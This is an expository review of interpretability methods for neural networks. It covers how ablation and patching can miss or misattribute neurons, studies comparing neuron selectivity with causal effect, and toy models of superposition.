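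Responsiveness matters because the same change in logits can have very different effects on probability. Raising one token's logit by 1.6 relative to all the others increases a probability of 50 percent to 83 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent to only 0.05 percent. A logit difference doesn't account for responsiveness, so neuron A could have a substantial effect on m and still never change the text if the context already makes both words very unlikely.

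Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect on the concept's probability by 84 percent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. With low alignment, pushing along the concept's direction could make the concept less likely. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in a small part of the residual stream, equivalent to 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and this part changed with the context. The direction that best promoted a concept in one context kept at most 40 percent of its alignment in another.

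A neuron's w · ∇m varies from prompt to prompt because the gradient changes while the write vector stays the same. The values 0.8 and 0.01 above therefore describe A and B on one prompt only. An average effect near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions on different prompts.

The estimate is also a straight-line approximation, so it can be inaccurate for large changes, and setting an activation to zero is often a large change. Researchers therefore tend to use it to narrow the search for single neurons or circuits. In the two-step experiment, Yavuz ranked neurons by this estimate and then ran the real intervention on the top 300.

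### How ablation can miss a neuron that the model uses

Redundancy is the simplest reason that ablating a neuron can have no effect even when the model uses it. Suppose two French neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, both suppress a later neuron that promotes "and". The later neuron's input is 1 − a₁ − a₂, and its activation equals the input if that is positive and zero otherwise. On French text, a₁ and a₂ are both 2.0, so the input is −3 and the later neuron is silent. If we ablate one French neuron by setting its activation to zero, the input rises to −1 and the later neuron stays silent. It fires only if we ablate both, which raises the input to 1.

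Both French neurons look unused when tested one at a time, because either one is enough to stop the later neuron from promoting "and". The first-order effect is also zero, because the later neuron is on the flat part of its activation function, where small changes in the input don't change the output. Patching in the other direction would reveal the French neurons' effect. In an English prompt, a₁ and a₂ are both zero and the later neuron is active, and setting either a₁ or a₂ to 2.0 silences it.

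*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also concludes, from a mathematical model of redundant units, that an ablation that has no effect is not enough evidence alone that a component is unimportant, nor is a successful patch that it is necessary. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) tested five cases in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and patching and zero ablation had clearly different effects in all of them.

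Ablating neurons together would reveal the redundancy, but Pythia 6.9B has about 137 billion possible pairs. Scores for single components can't reliably narrow the search, because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that they need not predict the effect of patching several at once. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows it by removing a known circuit, then looking for previously weak components that have become important. Its core experiments are on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had already documented backup components.

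It is hard to say how common this kind of redundancy is among MLP neurons. In Yavuz's two-step experiment, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their measured or estimated effects when altered alone, and our two French neurons would have scored zero on both.

### Self-repair by later layers

Later layers can also make up for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers, not neurons. When they ablated a layer, the logit of the model's preferred token often fell by much less than the layer had directly contributed to it.

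Ablating an attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

If a backup unit takes over only when the original is missing, ablation understates what the original does in the intact model. With erasure, where a later unit cancels part of the original's contribution, ablation correctly measures how much the output depends on the original. Suppose one unit adds x to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first unit also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3x. The first unit's direct contribution, x, overstates how much the logit depends on it.

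In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. They ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured repair as the difference between the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit and the fall in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

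When a head was ablated, a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the compensating. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, replaced at least 10 percent of the head's direct contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated most varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

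Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from later heads or neurons. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final matrix. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

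Those experiments ablated heads or layers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) intervened on MLP neurons in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much other units contributed to the verdict, including MLP neurons, attention-head coordinates (which they call "OV neurons") and directions derived from the weights.

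The contributions changed in roughly a straight line as the core signal weakened, whereas a backup that switches on after damage should contribute nothing new at first and then rise suddenly. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably; 52 of these opposed the core neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. The response was present before any ablation, and removing the core signal ended the opposition. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that was checked.

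If this holds more widely, a small effect from ablating an MLP neuron is usually a fair measure of its net influence, because the opposition is also present in the intact model. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the neurons by the words they promote or suppress, so the share of counterweights among them may not be typical. They also tested only a few steps within the normal range, which can rule out a sudden switch but not a gentle curve.

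Other evidence suggests that layers oppose each other in ordinary operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to partly reverse, mainly through its MLP, what the previous layer added. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Of the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer removed some almost completely and reinforced others.

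Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output up and down to check that the second layer was responding to it. Doubling the first layer's output made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the second layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, as it would in self-repair. They did not test single neurons, but a neuron that writes mainly in a direction the next layer removes would tend to have little effect on the output, however strongly it fires.

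### Tasks that do not need the concept

An ablation can also fail to change the output because the prediction didn't depend on the concept. The next token in a French sentence may be a number or a name that would be the same in English. Even when the next word is "et", the model may be able to copy it from earlier in the passage.

This makes average loss a weak test. Silencing the French neuron in Pythia 6.9B raised average loss on French text by 0.2 percent. If the loss was 2.5 to begin with, that rise could be a tiny increase on every token, or a jump from 2.5 to 3.0 on one token in a hundred with no change on the rest. In the second case, the neuron would matter a good deal for a few predictions, and a logit difference on prompts that test those predictions would show it.

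### How ablation can implicate the wrong neuron

An ablation can also have a large effect when the neuron carries no information about the concept. For example, Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions that offered two cities as possible capitals. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced the margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced it by 24 percent. By the usual standards, the model uses these neurons to answer questions about capitals.

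But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations had a typical magnitude of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 from one question to another. The model relies on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that it carries any information about which city is correct. The neurons might still track something that all the questions share, such as the multiple-choice format, since resampling from other capital questions couldn't reveal that.

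The problem is that zero was far outside the neurons' normal range. Ahmad and colleagues' scale for ablations, which they call doses, makes this easy to see. If a neuron has an activation of a when the concept is present and b when it is absent, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = (2v − a − b) / (a − b)

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value and −1 at its value without the concept. For our French neuron, with a = 2.0 and b = 0, zero ablation has a dose of −1, which matches the neuron's usual activation on English. For a neuron with an activation of 3.0 on French and 2.5 on everything else, zero ablation has a dose of −11. A large fall in m would then show how the model responds to an activation that it may never normally produce, but very little about how it processes French.

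Zero ablation can also understate a neuron's effect, because it barely changes a neuron that is already close to zero. This may partly explain why shifting neurons has sometimes worked where zeroing them failed. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling step fixed during the intervention, to prevent extreme values. Patching between matched prompts also helps, because both values come from real inputs.

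### Damage to other features

Polysemantic neurons can cause a different kind of false positive. Suppose our French neuron also fires on chemical formulas. Zeroing it throughout a French chemistry text could raise the loss because the model predicts the formulas less well, and we would wrongly attribute the increase to the neuron's role in predicting French.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, try to limit such damage by intervening only at certain activation levels. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden vector a layer outputs, not MLP neurons. They found that each coordinate's values on a given concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. So they set a coordinate to zero only when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average on the target concept. This range would cover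 about 99 percent of the values on that concept if they followed a bell curve exactly. When another concept produces a value outside the range, the coordinate keeps that value.

They tested this on news articles that a model had to sort into four categories. In GPT-2, they selected half the coordinates in the second-to-last layer. Zeroing them completely lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target category and by an average of 16 on the others. The range-limited version lowered it by 85 points and 6 points. But the model's probability for the correct answer in the other categories fell by 22 points under the range-limited version, compared with 16 under complete zeroing, so the range-limited version did less damage to the other categories on only one of the two measures.

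Llama-3.2-3B showed a smaller relative benefit with 30 percent of its coordinates selected. Accuracy on the target category fell by about 93 points either way, while the drop on the other categories shrank from 66 points to 48, which is still severe for categories the intervention was supposed to spare. Because the intervention altered so many coordinates at once, the results also can't show what any one of them does.

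Activation ranges are likely to be less useful for some MLP neurons, because they only work if a neuron fires at different strengths on different concepts. If a neuron fires equally strongly on French and on chemical formulas, no range can separate them. The experimenter then needs prompts that change the language and keep the formulas the same, or a different unit to intervene on, such as a learned direction that combines many neurons.

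## Studies that compared a neuron's correlation with its causal effect

Recording activations takes much less compute than intervening on neurons one at a time. If the neurons that track a concept most closely also affected the output most, researchers could choose neurons by their activations and skip most of the interventions. Several studies have tested this by scoring the same units on both correlation and causal effect, then comparing the scores. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different effects.

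### Selective units in image networks

Much of the early evidence comes from networks that classify images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image to the rest:

selectivity = (μ_top − μ_rest) / (μ_top + μ_rest)

Here μ_top is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In two of the three networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the grid of activations that one detector produces as it scans an image.

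Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero and measured the rise in loss on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They warned that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

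In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much ablating it changes overall accuracy, but they also measured the effect on each class. One unit in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point drop on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Likewise, ablating a neuron can affect a few tokens while barely changing the average loss on French text.

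For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by 10 points or more. Ablating more selective units also tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The worst result among 365 classes will show some drop even for an irrelevant unit, but in the examples Zhou and colleagues show, the classes with the largest drops fit what the unit responds to. Still, the class with the largest drop is sometimes not the one the unit is most selective for.

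Ablation shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units to begin with. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Lowering it further to 0.12 returned accuracy to its original level. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25 percent with α at 5.

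The selectivity could have moved from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these had become less selective too. So an image network can do well with few selective units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and the bed unit is evidence that it does.

### Encoded and used information in BERT

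Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) compared probes with interventions in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed directions from BERT's final hidden vectors, so their results are about whole representations, not single neurons. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label, then ran BERT's word prediction on the altered vectors.

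A probe on BERT's final vector was 85 percent accurate at telling whether a word starts a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information left the accuracy of BERT's word predictions unchanged at 94 percent. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62 percent, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 90 percent. So BERT's last step uses parts of speech but not phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the phrase boundaries in the final vector may be left over from earlier layers that used them.

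In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by about one percentage point.

Elazar and colleagues also report that, across six properties, probe accuracy had no correlation with how much BERT relied on the property. This result depends on how the probes are scored. The probe for named entities was 94 percent accurate, but always guessing the most common label would be right 86 percent of the time. Scoring each probe by how far it beats that baseline gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the fall in word-prediction accuracy.

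Six properties are too few to show whether probe accuracy is generally a useful guide to what a model uses. The largest fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Erasing grammatical relations such as subject and object meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, which left BERT 7 percent accurate, but removing 738 random dimensions left it only 12 percent accurate. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, and it shows that a model can encode a property clearly without using it at that point.

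Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made the comparison for single units. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the hidden vectors in multilingual BERT, not MLP neurons. They ranked the coordinates in three ways for each of 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer:

- The *linear* ranking uses the size of the weights in a linear probe.
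- The *Gaussian* ranking adds one coordinate at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve.
- The *difference* ranking uses no probe, only the difference in means between labels, such as masculine and feminine.

To compare the rankings, they gave probes only the top coordinates from each. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets and the linear ranking for large ones, while the difference ranking usually did worse than both. However, these results partly reflect the quality of the probe rather than the ranking. In some settings, one type of probe did better with the ranking reversed than the other type did with its own best coordinates.

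The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov ran interventions in English, Spanish and French. They shifted each ranking's top coordinates towards the average for the opposite label and counted how often BERT produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the difference ranking's top 50 coordinates caused this error on 37 percent of words. The linear ranking's top 50 caused it on 29 percent, and the Gaussian ranking's top 80 on 25 percent. The difference ranking also produced the most errors of this kind in most other settings, usually with fewer coordinates.

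The best ranking for probing was not the best for intervention. The difference ranking worked best for intervention, but it is also correlational, and the test favoured it. The intervention moves each coordinate by a multiple of the gap between the two averages, so the coordinates with the largest gaps, which this ranking selects, move furthest.

Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero produced none of the intended errors. It produced errors of any kind on only 1 percent of words, compared with 49 percent for shifting. In most settings, at least 200 of the 768 coordinates could be set to zero without changing the error rate. Someone who only tried zeroing might conclude that BERT doesn't use these coordinates for gender.

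However, the shifts were very large. The top coordinate moved by eight times the gap between the averages, and lower-ranked ones by smaller multiples. The top coordinate's dose was −15 on the scale from the previous section, where the opposite label's average is −1. Smaller shifts caused fewer of the intended errors. The 37 percent therefore shows that these coordinates can push BERT towards the other gender, but it probably overstates how much BERT relies on them at their usual values.

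### Descriptions and correlations in GPT-2 XL

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an outside audit of OpenAI's neuron descriptions, tested MLP neurons. Jing Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

They treated each description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Precision is then the share of phrases matching the description that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of phrases making the neuron fire that match the description. For probes, the two terms are usually defined the other way round. Average precision across the 300 neurons was 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the phrases that matched their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the phrases that made the neurons fire did not match.

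For example, GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron responded to them mainly after the word "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. The descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate in this test than the others.

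For the causal test, Huang and colleagues grouped the descriptions into common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and found tasks that depend on each concept and that GPT-2 XL always gets right. One task is to complete "The capital of Canada is". If a set of neurons represents the country, then replacing their activations with those from "The capital of France is" should make the model answer "Paris". They ran 256 pairs of prompts for each task and measured how often the answer changed as predicted.

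They ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of a matching GPT-4 description, at random, and by how strongly each neuron fired on the concept's words compared with the other words in the test prompts. For each ranking, they patched the top 1 percent of neurons, then the top 6 percent, and so on up to all of them.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones. On numbers, they did better than random neurons but still far worse than those chosen by correlation. Neurons chosen by correlation had much larger effects than random ones on every concept. In the first layer, the top 20 percent accounted for 80 percent of the effect of patching the whole layer. The activations were therefore informative about what the model uses, but the descriptions lost much of that information.

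The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from unrelated text. The first layer may also be an easy case. Its neurons receive context from only one attention layer, so swapping the activations of most neurons that respond to "Canada" is close to swapping the word itself. In the middle and later layers, patching had an effect only when it covered several consecutive layers.

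Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so the top 20 percent is 1,280 neurons. When they patched in one neuron's value from the prompt about France, the other neurons kept their values from the prompt about Canada. If information about the country is spread over hundreds of neurons, we would expect this result even if each of them contributes to the answer.

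### Effects on different outputs

The choice of output matters in more recent work too. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compared two ways of finding language neurons in the MLP layers of LLaMA2-7B. An existing method, LAPE, selects neurons by how likely they are to fire on text in each language. Le and Li's method traces the model's output score back through the layers to estimate each neuron's contribution, then selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated for one language.

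The researchers set the neurons selected for each language to zero, then gave the model a multiple-choice exam in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with one column per language. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected by activation (LAPE) | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
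| Equal number at random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Selected by contribution | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Removing the neurons selected by activation did less damage than removing random ones in all three languages. Removing those selected by contribution did much more damage in English and Vietnamese, but still less than removing random ones in Chinese. The neurons selected by contribution were also not specific to one language, since zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered the English score from 45.8 to 35.2 percent, nearly as much as zeroing the English set did.

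These exams may be the wrong test for LAPE's neurons. A model can choose the right option without writing in Vietnamese, so neurons that seem unimportant in an exam might still affect which language it writes in. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measured effects on language selectivity instead. It compared LAPE's neurons with those from another activation-based method and found that the neurons both methods selected were the most effective.

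In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) found a similar gap between a model's internal state and its answers. They used 60 personality questionnaire statements, each belonging to one of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. For each trait, they ranked MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B by average precision, using the neurons' values before the nonlinearity.

The researchers tried to make the model treat a statement as belonging to a different trait. They raised the 30 percent of neurons most selective for the new trait to nearly their highest observed values and lowered the 30 percent most selective for the original trait to nearly their lowest. When they did this in layer 16, a probe on that layer switched its prediction to the new trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits.

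The model's own answers were harder to change than the probe's output. When the model had to name the trait, altering 30 percent of the neurons across the whole model produced the intended answer about half the time at best. The model often named a third trait instead, in many cases extraversion. Altering only layer 16, which had reliably changed the probe's output, almost never produced the intended answer.

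A linear probe adds up evidence from the whole vector, so thousands of small changes in the same direction can change its output a lot. But the model's answer depends on how later layers use those changes. Measuring an intervention's effect with a probe can therefore make neurons seem much more influential than they are.

The experiment provides less evidence about the best individual detectors, because 30 percent of one layer in Llama 3 8B is about 4,300 neurons, and many of them must have been only weakly selective.

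### Agreement on the top unit

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) directly compared causal and correlational rankings of neurons. The models' task was to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The researchers use "neurons" to mean dimensions of an attention head's output, not MLP neurons. In each of five models, they found one to nine heads that the model relied on for the task, then ranked the dimensions inside those heads.

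The causal ranking ordered dimensions by how much the log probability of the right answer fell when each was set to zero. The correlational ranking ordered them by information gain, which is how much a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for a network record or for ordinary arithmetic. The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one of the five models.

Kadir and colleagues also used the top dimension from the causal ranking to detect retrieval prompts. The table shows its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random retrieval prompt above a random prompt of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5. The new data were network records from a different source, with trivia questions as the negative examples.

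| Model | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUC on original data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | The same | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Different, in the same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different, in different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Different, in the same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Different, in the same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one of the five models, but they are probably more alike than that suggests. In three of the other four models, the dimension with the largest causal effect was still an excellent detector on the original data, while random dimensions from the same heads averaged between 0.67 and 0.75. Several dimensions may carry nearly the same signal, as Kadir and colleagues suggest, so small differences could decide which ranks first. In Qwen3-8B, agreement on the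 head is little evidence that the rankings are similar, because only one head was left to choose from.

Qwen3-8B is a clearer case of a signal that no single dimension carries. Its one selected head was an almost perfect detector as a whole, but the dimension with the largest causal effect did no better than a random one. This is less surprising for a head than for an MLP layer, because a head's dimensions are not a privileged basis.

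The detectors built on single dimensions also transferred poorly. Even in Qwen3.5-4B, where the same dimension came first in both rankings, the detector's AUC fell from 1.0 to barely above chance. Detectors built on whole heads kept an AUC of 0.971 or higher in every model. A dimension can therefore come first in both rankings and still track something narrower than the concept it is labeled with.

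### How far activations can narrow the search

Selective neurons usually have larger effects than random ones. This was true in GPT-2 XL, and Ait Hou and Hwa found the same for neurons that separate two senses of a word. In models with up to 345 million parameters, fixing about 50 of these neurons at their average activations changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as fixing matched groups of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. In both cases, the absolute changes were tiny. LAPE's language neurons are the main exception, at least on exams.

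Among units that are already selective, the degree of selectivity is a much weaker guide to causal effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested ten units that each respond to a particular first name in GPT-2. These units are not neurons but parts of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. Ablating the unit for "Sid", which had a selectivity ratio of 321 to 1, had an effect of 0.34, while ablating the unit for "Carol", with a ratio of 14 to 1, had an effect of 0.60. Across the ten units, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few units, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that more selective units have smaller effects, and it does not support the assumption that they have larger ones.

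The first-order estimate from the previous section helps explain why extra selectivity adds so little. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by w · ∇m, and a correlational score reflects only the change in activation. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2.0 on a concept, but elsewhere one has an activation of 0.14 and the other 0.006. Their selectivity ratios are about 14 and 333. But replacing the activation on the concept with the one from elsewhere changes the first neuron's activation by 1.86 and the second's by 1.99, a difference of only 7 percent. Neurons can easily differ much more in w · ∇m, which can't be inferred from their activations.

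Correlation is therefore most useful for making a shortlist. A neuron whose activation is the same whether or not the concept is present can't pass information about the concept to the rest of the model, so a search for neurons that carry the concept can exclude it. Ranking the remaining neurons by importance requires an intervention, or at least an attribution score, for the particular output. The shortlist will also miss neurons that the model needs but that don't vary with the concept, such as the nearly constant ones that Yavuz found in questions about capitals.

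## How superposition spreads one concept over many neurons

When Jing Huang and colleagues patched single neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model's answers never changed, but patching 1,280 neurons of the first layer together had a large effect. The most common explanation for results like this is superposition. When a model represents more features than it has neurons, the features have to share neurons, and each feature may end up as a pattern over many of them.

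### A network small enough to work out by hand

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it. The input x holds n features. Each is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

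where h has only m numbers, fewer than n. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction in h that stands for feature i. The network uses the same directions to read the features back out, and b shifts the threshold for each one. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where the importance I_i sets the cost of an error on feature i. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much the feature helps with predicting text.

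Suppose only feature i is present, with a value of 1. Then h equals W_i, and the output for any feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j). Ideally this would be 1 for feature i itself and 0 for all the others. But m dimensions have room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more than m features, some of the products W_j · W_i can't be zero. They are the interference terms, and they make feature j look partly present, or partly cancelled, when only feature i is there. The loss on these one-feature inputs is

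Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The first sum gets smaller as the network represents more features, and the second gets larger as their directions overlap.

Without the ReLU, positive and negative interference increase the loss equally, and Elhage and colleagues point out that representing more features than there are dimensions is then never worthwhile. The network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference doesn't increase the loss when only one feature is present, because the output is zero with or without it. A slightly negative b_j also removes small amounts of positive interference.

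Putting two equally important features into one dimension shows why sparsity matters. One option is W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and always guesses the average for the second. The other is to share the dimension with W = [1, −1], which gives the features opposite directions. If only one feature is present, sharing recovers it perfectly because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. With b = 0 for the shared version, the expected losses are p/3 − p²/4 for keeping one feature and p²/3 for sharing.

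| Chance that each feature is present | Loss from keeping one | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. Ignoring a feature causes an error every time it occurs, while sharing causes one only when both features occur together, which happens with probability p².

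Gurnee and colleagues call this second problem simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, by contrast, only one feature is present, and the model has to avoid mistaking it for the other. Alternating interference is more frequent, but a nonlinearity can usually handle it by separating high values from lower ones. So features that rarely or never occur together are the best candidates for sharing neurons.

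### More features in the same space

The trained networks behaved as this arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained one of them to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network put the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the others. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it arranged all five in a pentagon.

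Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively. Gurnee and colleagues show how to remove this interference completely when features are either on or off and exactly one is on at a time. For five features, each direction needs a squared length of 1.447 and each threshold needs to be −0.447. The active feature's output is then 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours get 1.447 × cos 72° − 0.447 = 0, and the other two are negative before the ReLU.

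The same construction fits any number of features into two dimensions, but the squared length and the threshold grow quickly in size. With 100 features, the squared length is about 507 and the threshold about −506, so the network has to subtract one large number from another to get 1 or 0. Features with continuous values are harder to pack, because a weak version of one feature looks like interference from another.

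Importance affects which features share dimensions. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the less important features went into superposition first as sparsity rose, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. In a smaller test, the network switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition, or from superposition to giving it a dedicated dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network and finds that even when every feature is equally important, the best solution may superpose some features and leave out others, depending on the data and the width.

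The networks also tended to use perpendicular directions for features that often occur together, and interfering directions for features that exclude each other.

Interference also complicates reading a network from its weights. Each product W_j · W_i is in effect a connection from feature i to output j, and most of these connections are not useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it produces one output. The unwanted connections can still affect outputs. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors. An attacker can, for example, change many other features slightly so that their interference adds up on the target.

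### Storing features and computing them

In the network above, h has no nonlinearity of its own, so we can rotate it without changing any output. That makes it a model of the residual stream, which stores features that earlier layers have already computed in fewer dimensions than there are features. An MLP layer also has to compute new features, and it has fewer neurons than features. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind of superposition representational and the second computational.

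Elhage and colleagues made their model more like an MLP layer by applying a ReLU to h as well. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron in the best networks represented a single feature when features were common. As features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels of sparsity the same network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. However, the extra ReLU was unnecessary in this network, and training bypassed it where possible by keeping the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

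"Toy Models of Superposition" also trains networks to compute the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires a nonlinearity. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When 100 features were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute useful approximations for more than 40 of them. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while other neurons responded to several features.

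Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. The neuron would therefore look monosemantic to someone who checked only its top examples.

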